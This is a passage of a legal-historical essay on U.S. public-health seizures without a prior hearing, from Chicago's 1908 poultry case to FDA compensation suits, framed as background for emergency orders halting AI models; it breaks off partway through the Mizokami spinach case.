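# Public-health seizures without a prior hearing, from spoiled food to misbranded drugs, and what they suggest for halting an AI model

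## What is a seizure without a prior hearing?

In a seizure without a prior hearing, or summary seizure, officials take or destroy property before the owner has had a hearing. The U.S. Constitution normally requires the government to tell an owner what it intends to do and listen to the owner's response before it takes property. Courts have allowed exceptions in a few settings, including tax collection, war and protecting public health. Two Supreme Court decisions, a 1908 case about poultry in cold storage and a 1950 case about vitamin capsules, are standard authorities for the exception in food and drug law.

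### The rule and its reasons

The rule rests on two clauses of the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids any state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to do the same in almost the same words. The Fifth, ratified in 1791, did not apply to the states. Until the Fourteenth was ratified in 1868, anyone with a grievance against a state government had to rely on that state's own constitution and laws, according to the National Constitution Center. The Fourteenth also applies to cities, because a city gets its powers from its state. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a Chicago food ordinance as an act of the state.

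According to the Constitution Annotated (2022), a reference work by Congress's research service, the Court has read the two clauses as setting the same procedural limits. So courts can apply the reasoning of a decision about Chicago's food inspectors to a federal agency, and vice versa.

Procedural due process has two main parts, notice and a hearing. Notice means that the owner learns what the government proposes and why, in time to respond. The hearing must be before someone impartial, but it need not resemble a trial. In some settings, a chance to answer the charge informally is enough at first, provided that a fuller hearing follows. Neither clause sets the timing, so judges have decided it case by case.

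The main reason for holding the hearing first is the risk of mistakes. Due process allows the government to take property when it has good grounds, but guards against seizures made in error. An official who has talked only to colleagues may have made a mistake that the owner could quickly correct. For example, the laboratory may have tested a different batch, or the label may belong to the next crate. The *Constitution Annotated* draws a second reason from the Supreme Court's cases: people have an interest in being able to defend their property even when doing so would not change the result. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Court relied on such reasons to strike down laws that let a seller have household goods taken from a buyer's home by filing a one-sided application and posting a bond.

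The rule has never been absolute, and the exception for summary action is about as old as the American case law on the rule. One of the Court's earliest decisions on the Fifth Amendment clause, from 1855, concerned a customs collector whom the Treasury accused of owing it money. According to FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment*, the Treasury issued a warrant and seized the collector's property without a hearing, and he had to sue to get it back. The Court acknowledged that settled practice called for a trial before the government took property, but it upheld the seizure because English law had made an exception for collecting debts owed to the crown.

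### Three times for a hearing

Suppose a city inspector opens a crate of pork in a butcher's cold room and thinks it smells rotten. The butcher insists the smell comes from the drain. One of them is wrong, but nobody there can prove which. The law could give the butcher a hearing at any of three times, and the timing largely determines who bears the harm of a mistake.

The city could hold a prior hearing, which is a chance to contest the government's claim before it acts. If the inspector is wrong, the butcher loses a morning and perhaps pays a lawyer, but he keeps his pork. If the pork really is rotten, he might sell it before the hearing, and his customers could get sick. Prior hearings are also expensive for the city if its inspectors find suspect meat every day.

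Alternatively, the inspector could seal the crate or take it away at once, and the city could give the butcher a hearing within days. Lawyers call this a "post-deprivation" hearing because the owner contests the government's claim after it has acted. Acting first protects the public immediately, and if the inspector was wrong, the butcher gets the meat back after losing the use of it for a while. How much harm that does depends on what the government took. The *Constitution Annotated* describes a Los Angeles driver who paid $134.50 to recover a towed car and could not get a hearing on the fee until 27 days after the towing. In 2003 the Supreme Court found the delay reasonable because the driver had lost only the use of the money, and the city could compensate him with interest. Pork may spoil in 27 days, so the butcher could win his hearing and still get back meat he can't sell.

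The last possibility is that the inspector destroys the pork on the spot and the butcher gets a hearing only if he sues. This later hearing protects the owner much less, because he must find a lawyer, wait for a trial and argue about the condition of meat that no longer exists. Counsel for the storage company told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1908 that destroying the goods would destroy the evidence with them. In a 1982 case about a worker whose discrimination claim a state agency had let lapse, the Court called an independent damages suit "a lengthy and speculative process" that would never make the claimant entirely whole. A crate of pork is also probably worth less than the cost of suing over it, so the butcher may just accept the loss. The public then gets fast protection against bad meat at little visible expense, but nobody examines the inspector's mistakes.

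Courts have not picked one of these times for every case. Roughly, the harder a loss is to repair, the earlier the hearing has to come, and the more urgent the danger, the longer it can wait. In 1970 the Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because people on the edge of subsistence could lose food and shelter while they waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards, with back payment for anyone who won. The benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions turned on fairly routine data. *Mathews* also supplied the test that courts now use for questions of this kind. A court considers:

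- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those extra safeguards.

Whether the government must hold a hearing first also depends on the kind of property. Annenberg Classroom's *Notice And Hearing Required Before Home Is Seized* summarizes a 1993 ruling that the government must give notice and a full hearing before it takes someone's house and land, except in an emergency, such as a danger that the owner will destroy evidence. The Court gave more weight to the interest in a home than in a car or a boat.

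Summary seizure to protect public health is at the far end of this range. The Constitution Annotated limits the exception to unusual cases in which officials must act at once to prevent an immediate threat to the public, the private interest can reasonably be considered less important, and the owner gets a full hearing later. Its examples include the seizure of contaminated food and drugs, for which it cites both the 1908 and the 1950 decisions. Like most of its examples, these decisions predate *Mathews*, so neither Court weighed the interests as a judge would today. The description also fits the poultry in the 1908 case better than the vitamins in the 1950 case, since nobody claimed that the vitamin capsules would hurt anyone.

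### The legal terms

The city's authority over the butcher comes from the police power, which, despite its name, is a state's general power to make laws for health, safety and order. States can pass this power on to their cities. Congress has no such general power, so federal food and drug law relies on Congress's authority over commerce between the states. The statute in the 1950 case therefore applied to goods that were moving in interstate commerce or had already moved in it.

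A nuisance is a thing or use of property so harmful to others that the law allows it to be stopped or removed. Examples from earlier cases cited in the 1908 opinion include illegal fishing nets, river dams that a health board wanted removed, and a horse that a health board believed had glanders, a contagious disease. The Court also classed unfit food kept for sale as a nuisance "of the most dangerous kind". Whether something is a nuisance is a question of fact, so if the horse was healthy, it was not a nuisance, regardless of what the board had declared.

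A seizure without a prior hearing rests on an ex parte finding, which is a decision on the facts made by an official who has heard only the government's side. An inspector makes one when she decides, without hearing from the butcher, that his pork is rotten. Officials could hardly work without such findings, but their effect depends on whether they can be challenged later. If the inspector's finding is final, she has in effect acted as witness and judge in her own case. If it is provisional, the butcher can reopen the whole question in court, and her finding settles only what happens to the pork in the meantime.

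The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950) involved a different kind of proceeding, the libel action. In food and drug law, this is a federal suit against the goods themselves, in which the government asks a court to condemn them. It is unrelated to defamation, and its procedure is modelled on admiralty, the law of ships and cargoes. Under the statute in that case, the government filed its libel in the federal district court for the place where the goods were, and an officer then seized them under that court's process. The owner could appear as a claimant and contest the charge, and either side could demand a jury. An owner who faced several libel actions over the same issues could ask for a single trial.

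### Holding, condemning and destroying

People often use "seizure" for three acts with different consequences: detention, condemnation and destruction. Officials detain goods when they seal them, store them or forbid anyone to move them. The goods still exist, and the owner still has a claim to them. Condemnation is a formal decision that the goods are unlawful and that the owner has no right to sell them as they are. Destruction physically eliminates the goods, so no later decision can reverse it.

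Chicago's ordinance required its inspectors to "forthwith seize, condemn and destroy" putrid food wherever they found it, and did not provide for anyone else to review the decision first. Under the federal statute in the 1950 case, no single official could do all this. An agency official made a finding, the Attorney General decided whether to sue, and only a court could condemn the goods, which the government was merely holding until then.

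The two arrangements also differ in who has to go to court. In a libel action the government starts the case, and the owner can have a hearing if he wants one. After a summary destruction, the owner gets a hearing only if he sues. The U.S. Supreme Court softened this in 1908 by requiring officials, once sued, to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit.

Holding goods can also do serious harm, even if they are never destroyed. Fresh meat spoils while officials hold it, and goods that keep well can lose their market because customers hear of the seizure and shops stop ordering. In 1950 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that several seizures at once can do a business irreparable damage, but it did not think this entitled the owner to an earlier hearing.

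### The two decisions and the question about AI

In the 1908 case the Court held that Chicago's inspectors could seize and destroy food that was unfit to eat without first hearing the owner or the warehouse that stored it. The case concerned 47 barrels of allegedly putrid poultry. The owner was protected by his right to sue afterwards, when the inspectors' finding would not bind him.

In the 1950 case, the Court allowed federal officials to start eleven seizures of a vitamin product after finding probable cause, which means reasonable ground to believe the law has been broken. The officials had concluded that a misleading sales booklet made the product "misbranded". The Court held that the distributor had no right to a hearing on that finding because it would get a full one in the libel actions (the court cases against the seized goods) and only property was at stake.

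Both decisions concern physical goods. An AI model consists mainly of its model weights, numbers learned in training that its owner can store, copy or delete. An emergency halt order is a government order, effective before any hearing, to stop training, running or offering such a model. In June 2026 an order took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline, and proposals for emergency powers have followed. Does the reasoning that let Chicago destroy poultry, and let federal officials seize a harmless vitamin product, also support an order to halt a dangerous AI model? If so, what hearing would the government owe the developer afterwards?

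## Why could Chicago destroy poultry before hearing the owner?

### The dispute over 47 barrels

Nearly all the facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908) come from the company's complaint. The company ran a warehouse where food dealers paid to keep their goods cold. By its account, it took in about $20,000 worth of goods on an average day, sent out about as much, and had about $2 million worth in storage. On or about 2 October 1906, a wholesale dealer delivered 47 barrels of poultry, which the company was to keep and return on demand. The company said the poultry was in good condition on arrival and would stay that way for three months if left undisturbed.

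On 2 October, city officials demanded that the company hand over the barrels of poultry for destruction, saying the poultry had become "putrid, decayed, poisonous or infected". They relied on section 1161 of the municipal code, which required inspectors to destroy putrid food on the spot. The section covered perishable food anywhere except in a private home, from a market stall to a freight house, and inspectors could enter "at any time of any day". Whoever had charge of the food had to keep it wholesome.

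The company refused, arguing that the section deprived people of property without due process of law. The officials then closed the warehouse and threatened to arrest and imprison anyone who tried to move goods in or out before the company gave up the 47 barrels. The officials had no complaint about the other food in the warehouse, but the company said it had not been able to receive or deliver anything since the closure.

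The company sued in federal court to stop the officials from taking or destroying the poultry and from interfering with the rest of its business. It later alleged that they were also threatening to destroy other food the same way whenever they thought it was bad. The dealer, who stood to lose the poultry, was not a party to the case.

### A ruling on the pleadings

The city filed a demurrer, an objection that the plaintiff would have no case even if all its factual claims were true, so it never had to prove that the poultry was rotten. No inspector testified, and no court determined the condition of the birds.

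The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Chicago even though, on a demurrer, it had to assume that the plaintiff's facts were true, and the company had said that its poultry was wholesome. It could do so because the company's lawyer, L. A. Stebbins, had attacked the ordinance itself, whatever the state of these particular barrels. He told the Court that there was "but one question in this case", which was whether section 1161 was unconstitutional because it did not provide for notice and a hearing before inspectors destroyed food. He had little choice, since the company had not claimed that the two sides came from different states, and so the federal courts could hear the case only if it raised a constitutional claim. A complaint only that the inspectors had made a mistake would have belonged in a state court.

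In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago*, the trial judge, Kohlsaat (1907), thought the ordinance was valid and dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction because it raised no real constitutional question. He rejected the city's other argument, that the company was only a warehouseman whose storage charges could not reach the $2,000 a federal case then required. The sum the company claimed, he reasoned, might include the value of the goods or the damage to its business.

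The U.S. Supreme Court said this was a mistake, because a court must decide a constitutional claim even if it thinks the claim is wrong. The justices decided the claim themselves and agreed with Kohlsaat that the ordinance was valid, so they corrected his reason for dismissing the suit but affirmed the dismissal. They ruled on 7 December 1908, more than two years after the officials had demanded the barrels. The company had claimed only that the poultry would keep for three months, and the opinion does not record what became of it.

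### Justice Peckham's argument

Stebbins had conceded that the state could regulate food and that officials could destroy putrid food after giving the owner or warehouse a hearing. The only dispute was whether the hearing had to come before the destruction.

Justice Rufus Peckham, who wrote the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, started from the state's duty to protect the lives and health of its people. Rotten food kept for sale threatens both, so the law treats it as a nuisance. American and English law had long let officials remove nuisances without going to court first.

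Peckham then wrote that the right to destroy food is "based upon the fact that the food is not fit to be eaten", so an inspector's honest belief that it is unfit is not enough.

The owner can therefore dispute the inspector's opinion in court afterwards. Peckham put the burden of proof on the officials, although in an ordinary damages suit the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant did something wrong.

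Paradoxically, the inspector can act on his finding at once because it has so little legal weight; the Constitution would require a hearing first if the finding were final. But burned poultry can't be recovered even if a court later rejects the finding, so the argument works only if money is an adequate substitute for the goods. That seems a fair assumption for poultry that a dealer was going to sell anyway, provided he can collect the money.

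Peckham reasoned that the officials did not need to show an emergency because the need for a prior hearing is "to a great extent within legislative discretion". If lawmakers could reasonably think that unfit food called for immediate action, their decision "would not be a subject for review by the courts". The inspectors did not have to prove that these 47 barrels were too dangerous to leave for a week, because the city council had already made that judgment for perishable food in general. The owner could later ask a jury to decide whether the food was bad, but not whether the city could have waited.

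### The Yonkers dams

Peckham took much of this reasoning from state courts, which had already decided what boards of health owed to people whose property they destroyed. He relied on a New York case in which the Yonkers board of health declared some dams on the Nepperhan River a nuisance and ordered their removal. The board consisted mostly of city politicians and officials, including the mayor. John Copcutt asked the courts to review the order.

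Judge Earl, in *People Ex Rel. Copcutt v. Bd. of Health* (1893), found nothing in the statutes that gave Copcutt a hearing. He said they would be unconstitutional if the board's decision were final, because people would then hold their property at the mercy of "men holding ephemeral positions", many of them uneducated and unfit to act as judges. He upheld the statutes by ruling that the decision was not final. This did not help Copcutt much, because the board could act on its own inspection without hearing anyone, and a higher court could not review that kind of finding. He would have to bring a separate suit over the dams themselves.

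Earl also said that officials should not destroy property unless they knew it was a nuisance. If they had doubts, they should go to court first, so that a judgment would protect them. An owner could also ask a court to forbid the destruction before it happened, if the case met the usual conditions for such an order.

Peckham left out both of these points when he summarized the case in 1908 and mentioned only the suit for damages. Both would have helped the storage company. Its poultry was in a freezer, so the officials probably had time to see a judge, and the company was already in court asking for an order to stop them. But state courts did not all agree with Earl on this. Peckham also cited a Massachusetts case in which the judges held that they had no power under that state's statute to stop a board of health from removing a nuisance.

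### The horse that did not have glanders

In another Massachusetts case, two of the state's three commissioners on animal diseases signed an order declaring that Caleb Miller's horse had glanders. Members of the Rehoboth board of health then killed the horse. One commissioner testified that he was the only one of the three who had examined it, and that a physician was with him. Miller sued the men who had killed the horse. The trial judge found that it had not had glanders but still ruled for the defendants.

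Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, overturned that ruling in *Miller v. Horton* (1891), writing for a majority of the state's highest court. The statute let officials kill infected horses, and this horse was not infected, so the order did not protect the officials from liability. Holmes accepted that nobody can hold a jury trial before killing an animal that may be spreading disease, but he did not think this allowed the state to make the owner bear the loss from a mistake without ever hearing him. The state could promise to compensate people whose animals turned out to be healthy. Otherwise, officials would have to act "at their peril", and the owner would get his hearing by suing them.

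Holmes took seriously the obvious reply to this, that public safety may require killing every horse a competent board believes to be infected, and that the owners of healthy ones must accept the loss. The same court had already let a board of health make importers pay to disinfect all imported rags, including clean ones, and the owners of healthy horses could arguably be treated the same way.

Holmes answered that lawmakers can choose, within limits, which things to treat as dangerous, but an owner must get a hearing on whether his property is one of them. An importer could dispute whether his rags were imported, but not whether they were infected, because the rule covered all imported rags. Miller could dispute whether his horse had glanders because the statute covered only horses with the disease.

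A broader law leaves the owner with less to dispute. Chicago's ordinance covered rotten food, so an owner could argue that his poultry was not rotten. If the city had banned all "undrawn" poultry, meaning birds with their entrails still inside, he could have argued only about whether the entrails were there. *A Preliminary Study of the Effects of Cold Storage on Eggs, Quail* (Wiley, Pennington and colleagues, 1908), a federal study that also covered chickens, describes a 1906 proposal in Chicago's city council to exclude all undrawn poultry from the city's trade.

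Under Holmes's solution, officials must pay for their mistakes, and he admitted that "few people could be found to carry out orders on these terms". Three judges dissented largely for this reason. Justice Devens wrote for them that nobody would volunteer for a board of health if they had to pay damages for errors of judgment. He would have made the commissioners' decision final if they had acted fairly and honestly. Peckham quoted Holmes on the owner's right to a later hearing, but did not discuss how officials would react to the risk of paying damages.

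### Fishing nets, and property of great value

Peckham cited a precedent from his own court, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawton v. Steele* (1894). Under New York law, any fishing net in the state's waters in violation of the fishing laws was a public nuisance. Anyone could destroy such a net, and game officers had to. A game officer named Steele destroyed fifteen nets he found in and beside Black River Bay. The owners sued for $525, and a jury awarded them $216, a little under $15 a net. New York's higher courts overturned the award, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their decision.

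The statute barred suits over the destruction of these nets, but Justice Brown, writing for the majority in 1894, read that bar narrowly enough to allow a later hearing. An owner who had not broken the fishing laws could recover his nets or sue for their value, and the officer would have to prove that he had been entitled to take them. Peckham quoted this passage in 1908, and it supports his main point well.

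He did not quote what Brown had said about value. Much of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in 1894 compared the cost of a hearing with the value of the property. Going to court over a $15 net would cost far more than the net was worth, so the state might give up enforcing the law. Brown therefore allowed summary destruction of property that was "of little value" and clearly in illegal use. He thought a ship was different, even one used for smuggling. Letting an official destroy something so valuable on his own judgment would put "a dangerous power in the hands of a custom officer", and the owner would have good reason to say he had been denied due process. Brown used the same distinction to explain several state decisions that had gone the other way, which involved boats, a horse, and the teams and supplies of a lumbering business.

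It is unclear how this limit would have applied to the poultry. Brown had included unwholesome meat in his list of things that officials could destroy without a court order. But the 47 barrels were worth very little only if the poultry was rotten, which the two sides disputed. If it was good, it might have been worth quite a lot, and no court worked out a value. In the fishing case, nobody disputed where the nets had been or what the fishermen had used them for, so an official was much less likely to make a mistake. *Lawton* is good authority for giving the owner a later hearing, but its reasons for skipping the earlier one fit Chicago's poultry less well.

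Brown was also less willing than Peckham to defer to lawmakers. He wrote that a legislature's view of its police power "is not final or conclusive, but is subject to the supervision of the courts". In his view, courts should ask whether a measure is reasonably necessary for its purpose and not unduly oppressive to individuals. Peckham did not apply this test to the destruction of food already in a freezer.

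Three justices dissented in *Lawton*. Chief Justice Fuller, writing for them, argued that officials may do only what is necessary to end a nuisance. Removing the nets and keeping them would have ended the illegal fishing, so there was no need to destroy them, however cheap they were. Justice David Brewer, who joined Fuller's dissent, was the only dissenter in the Chicago case. He gave no reasons in 1908, but Fuller's argument applies at least as strongly to barrels of poultry in cold storage and may well be why Brewer dissented.

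### Could the poultry have waited?

The company's best argument was that there was plenty of time for a hearing, because the poultry was in cold storage and would stay as it was for three months.

Peckham replied by asking what would happen to the food in the meantime and, if it stayed with the company, how the city could be sure that nobody would remove it. The city would probably need a guard, who would cost money and might fail to stop a removal. The hearing might also drag on indefinitely.

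That is a fairly weak answer to this company. The officials had already stopped all goods from leaving the building, so they could evidently keep the 47 barrels there. They might also have sealed the barrels or moved them to another cold store. Peckham did not consider whether holding the poultry would have protected the public just as well as destroying it.

His answer works better as a defense of the ordinance in general. The same section covered fish on a market stall in July, where a week's delay would be absurd. A city council could reasonably decide not to have inspectors and owners argue about which food could wait. But a rule designed for the market stall also let the city destroy food in a freezer, where the reason for it hardly applied.

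The science of the time partly supports each side. Wiley and colleagues published their study on 23 November 1908, ten days after the lawyers argued the case. They quoted a pamphlet by lawyers for the cold-storage warehouses, who said Chicago stored about 20 million pounds of poultry a year. Dealers in the same pamphlet claimed frozen poultry would keep for a year, two years or longer, so the storage company's claim of three months was modest by the standards of its trade. The government chemists agreed that freezing almost stops ordinary decay, although some changes continue in frozen flesh.

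They were more worried about what happened after the food left storage. Food that had been stored for a long time seemed more vulnerable to infection when it came out. Dealers commonly thawed birds in cold water and put them on a shelf for sale, and three or four days might pass before anyone cooked them. If this is right, poultry locked in a freezer was not a danger to anybody until someone took it out, so Peckham was right to ask how the city could keep it there. And if the birds were already rotten when the dealer delivered them, they would still be rotten after three months in the freezer.

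### Evidence and other uses

Peckham never directly answered the company's point that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. He came closest when he put the burden of proof on the officials, so that in principle missing evidence would hurt their case, not the owner's.

That is some protection, since the judge in Miller's case found that the horse had been healthy even though it was dead by the time of the trial. But a jury would hear an inspector describe what he had seen and smelled, and a dealer who was not there when the inspector opened the barrel might have little to say in reply. A sample would have helped whichever side was right, but neither section 1161 nor the Court required inspectors to keep one.

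It also wasn't obvious in 1906 what counted as wholesome. One dealer in the warehouse pamphlet said that properly frozen undrawn birds carried no risk of poisoning. On 17 October 1906, about two weeks after the officials came for the barrels, a Doctor Cavana told a meeting of railway surgeons in Chicago that he had found intestinal bacteria in the flesh of all 100 undrawn birds he tested. Wiley and colleagues reported both views, and their own bacterial tests had so far shown little difference between drawn and undrawn birds. An inspector could easily spot a badly rotten chicken, but in less extreme cases he might make a mistake that an expert witness could have corrected.

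Finally, the company objected that decayed food still has some value for purposes other than eating. Peckham called this value "a mere incident" and said it did not protect food that was "plainly kept to be sold at some time as food". This is reasonable if destruction is the only reliable way to keep rotten meat off the market. He did not ask whether the city could have let the owner sell it for another use under supervision. The sums were probably small, so this omission seems less serious than his silence about the evidence.

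### The closed warehouse

Besides demanding the barrels, the officials had taken the much more drastic step of shutting down the entire business until the company gave in. Peckham wrote that this "would seem to have been arbitrary and wholly indefensible". But the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the closure was unconstitutional, because Stebbins told the Court that he would lay no stress on it. He wanted a ruling on whether the city could destroy food without a prior hearing.

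This may have been a sensible choice, given what had happened at trial. Kohlsaat had held that "under no possible construction of the ordinance" could the officials claim a right to stop the whole business. He reasoned that if the officials had no authority from the state, their acts were private wrongs, which the Fourteenth Amendment does not reach because it restricts only states. The company would have to complain about the closure in a state court. On this view, the more clearly officials exceeded their powers, the less a federal court could do about it under the Constitution. The Supreme Court described this reasoning without approving or rejecting it.

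Peckham's remark about the closure is therefore only a comment that later courts do not have to follow. Still, none of the older cases he discussed would have justified the closure. They let officials remove a net, a dam or a sick horse because the thing itself was a nuisance. Nobody had claimed that the rest of the food in the warehouse was bad, and the officials were holding it only to make the company hand over the poultry.

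## Can an owner still recover when the officials were wrong?

In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food without a hearing. Justice Peckham reasoned that the owner was "amply protected" by his right to sue the inspector afterwards, but few owners could win that suit today.

An owner can almost never win damages from federal inspectors. The federal government takes their place in court, and it has kept its immunity for most seizures. City and state inspectors have their own protections, which vary by state. An owner can often get seized goods back if they still exist.

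### City and state inspectors

If a Chicago inspector burned 47 barrels of sound poultry today, the owner could sue him under state law for the value of the birds, which is the suit Peckham had in mind. But many states have since passed laws that protect public employees from claims over their official decisions, or that pay owners only from public funds, up to a limit. Peckham assumed the suit would be available and did not say whether a city could still skip the prior hearing if the state abolished that suit.

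The owner could also sue in federal court under section 1983, a civil-rights statute from 1871 that allows suits against state and local officials who violate the Constitution. The inspector would claim qualified immunity, which protects an official from damages unless he violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. He could cite the 1908 decision to show that the Constitution did not require a hearing before he acted. If he had misjudged the poultry, immunity would still protect him as long as the mistake was reasonable.

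Cities do not have qualified immunity, but the owner would have to show that a city policy violated the Constitution. The lack of a hearing before the seizure would not be enough, because the Court accepted that in 1908, even though its reason was that the owner could sue afterwards. He would have a stronger argument if he never got a hearing, before or after the seizure, since the 1908 decision did not allow officials to deny him both.

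### Federal inspectors and the Westfall Act

For decades, courts mostly refused to hold federal officials liable under state law for what they did in their jobs. In January 1988, in *Westfall v. Erwin*, the Supreme Court limited this protection to decisions that involved discretion. Congress restored and widened it later that year in the Westfall Act.

Under that act, when an owner sues a federal food inspector for negligence, the Attorney General certifies that the inspector was doing his job, and the United States replaces him as the defendant. The case continues under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 statute that lets people sue the federal government for some wrongs by its employees. If an exception in that statute covers the claim, the owner loses and can't go back to suing the inspector for negligence. The owner can still sue the inspector personally for violating the Constitution,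 but the Supreme Court has allowed such suits against federal officials in only a few settings.

Even without the exceptions, the Tort Claims Act offers much less than Peckham promised. A judge decides the case without a jury, and the owner has to prove a "negligent or wrongful act", not just that his food was good. Congress also excluded claims based on what an employee did while "exercising due care" in carrying out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one, according to the text quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1995). If an inspector tests a crop carefully and gets a false result, the government owes nothing. Holmes had held in the glanders case that the officials owed damages for this kind of innocent mistake.

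### Cyanide in two grapes

The government also keeps its immunity for "discretionary" functions. This exception applies if the official had a choice to make and it was the kind of choice that depends on public policy. The exception defeated a very large claim over imported fruit in the 1990s, and Judge Stapleton described the events in detail in *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995).

On 2 March 1989 an anonymous caller told the U.S. Embassy in Chile that someone would inject fruit bound for the United States with cyanide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held incoming Chilean fruit over a weekend, found no poison and announced that it considered the call a hoax. A second caller then claimed that some fruit already contained cyanide. FDA staff in Philadelphia doubled their inspections, and on 12 March an inspector found two grapes with apparent punctures surrounded by white rings.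 A third grape in the same crate had a slit.

The FDA's Philadelphia laboratory mashed both punctured grapes, and three tests indicated cyanide. A second FDA laboratory, in Cincinnati, tested some of the same mash and the third grape but could not confirm this. The Philadelphia technicians also tested other grapes from the crate and its packing materials, and found nothing. The FDA's commissioner received all these results in the early hours of 13 March. That day he barred Chilean fruit from entering the country and ordered the fruit already on the market withdrawn and destroyed. He lifted the import ban four days later, after no further evidence of tampering turned up.

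About 2,400 Chilean growers and exporters, a shipping line and three U.S. fruit companies claimed more than $210 million. They first had to ask the FDA for compensation. According to *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*, a critical account of the dispute, the agency took the full six months the law allowed and denied all 2,400 Chilean claims.

In court, the growers blamed the laboratory technicians rather than the commissioner. They said the technicians should have saved part of each punctured grape for a second test, written down their observations at the time and considered how cyanide behaves in fruit. If the technicians had tested properly, the growers argued, the commissioner would not have acted against the fruit.

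The federal appeals court in Philadelphia dismissed the case by 7 votes to 6, before any trial. Judge Stapleton assumed that the technicians had been negligent but held that this made no difference, because the commissioner's discretionary decision had caused the losses and the claim was therefore "based upon" that decision. The court never decided whether the tests were wrong. GAO's *Food Tampering* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, had found that the FDA acted on sound evidence.

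Stapleton worried mainly about how officials would behave if the growers won. Officials never have perfect information, so they have to decide when what they have is good enough to act on. If a mistake could cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, the next commissioner might wait for more tests while people kept eating the fruit.

Judge Roth, dissenting for the other six judges, replied that testing a grape for cyanide involves chemistry, not policy. The growers accepted that the commissioner could order tests and remove poisoned fruit from the market. They complained that the technicians had ignored the FDA's own manual. Roth thought the fear of paying damages, if it changed anything, would make laboratories more careful. She suspected that the growers might have trouble proving that the technicians had caused their losses, but she would have left that question for later in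 the case.

Roth seems right about the laboratory work. But the commissioner probably had a real choice, because he acted knowing that the second laboratory had found nothing. The problem is that Stapleton's rule also covers much easier cases. The government would owe nothing even if a laboratory mixed up its samples and the commissioner relied on one clear but false result.

Other growers have faced the same exception. Seaside Farms (2017), a South Carolina tomato grower, said in a petition to the Supreme Court that another federal appeals court had used the exception to dismiss a claim that the FDA failed to follow its own policies.

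### What *Martin v. United States* changed

The Supreme Court returned to the Tort Claims Act in 2025, in a case about an FBI raid on the wrong house. In 2017, agents looking for a suspected gang member broke into a family's home near Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and handcuffed a resident. The family sued, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, rejected all their claims.

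The Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit, but on narrow grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that the Eleventh Circuit had given the government an extra defense whenever its agents were furthering federal policy and otherwise complying with federal law. The justices rejected that defense, which few owners of seized food would ever have faced. The Harvard Law Review's *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025) describes the Eleventh Circuit's reading as an outlier.

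The family lost its other main argument, that a 1974 amendment to the act overrides the exception for discretionary functions. Congress passed the amendment after federal agents raided the wrong homes in Illinois, and it allows suits over certain intentional wrongs by law-enforcement officers. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether raiding the wrong house counts as a discretionary function. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that it does.

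The Eleventh Circuit heard the case again in March 2026. Judge Adalberto Jordan said his court had published more than 60 decisions on the exception, "and they're all over the place", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘It’s very hard.’ FBI raid on Atlanta family stumps federal judge* (2026). CBS News's *Appeals court allows Atlanta family to pursue FBI agent over mistaken raid* reported that the panel later ruled the exception still protected the government, but the agent who led the raid did not have immunity. The judges thought a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake.

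FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules* adds that all three judges urged the full court to reconsider the precedents that had forced them to dismiss the claims against the government. They argued that a careless mistake during an operation is different from a deliberate policy decision, which is similar to what Roth said about the grapes. The Cato Institute's *Martin v. United States Brief* asks the full court to take the case.

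So far, *Martin* has barely helped owners of seized food. If the full Eleventh Circuit adopts the panel's view, an owner there could argue that a botched laboratory test is a careless mistake too. The claim against the agent looks more like the lawsuit Peckham described, but it probably won't help these owners either. It rests on the old right to be secure at home against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to allow personal suits against federal officials over other rights.

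### Goods that the government is holding

Another exception bars claims arising from the "detention of any goods or merchandise" by customs or other law-enforcement officers. In *United States v. Cases More or Less* (1957), a federal appeals court relied on it to rule out damages against the United States for a food and drug seizure. *United States v. 2,116 Boxes of Boned Beef* (Kelly, 1981) concerned beef from 273 steers with implants of an illegal drug. An appeals court applied the exception to that seizure in 1984, according to Syfert, a database of court decisions.

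The 1957 court also cited a statute that applies when an owner wins a condemnation case. The government must return his goods at once. But if officials had reasonable cause to seize them, the judge issues a certificate saying so. The owner then can't recover his court costs, and the person who made the seizure can't be sued for it. Under the 1908 rule, though, reasonable cause was no defense if the food turned out to be good.

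Congress narrowed the exception for detained goods in 2000. It no longer covers some property that officials seized for forfeiture, if the owner kept his rights in it and was not convicted of a related crime. Food and drug law uses the term "condemnation" rather than "forfeiture", so an owner of seized food would have to persuade a court that the change applied to him. He would still have to prove negligence, and the other exceptions could bar his claim.

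### The spinach growers who were paid

One family recovered most of what a mistaken food seizure cost them, but only because Congress passed a law for them. In *Mizokami v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Court of Claims described them as the country's largest growers of summer spinach. They farmed in Colorado and sold mainly to packing companies in the East.

In August 1962 the FDA tested samples from two shipments of spinach to a New Jersey company and reported heptachlor, a pesticide it did not allow on spinach in any amount. On 10 August it told the company to stop using the spinach and had the local health board block the rest. On 14 August the government filed a libel action against 418 bushels. The FDA officially notified the growers three days later.

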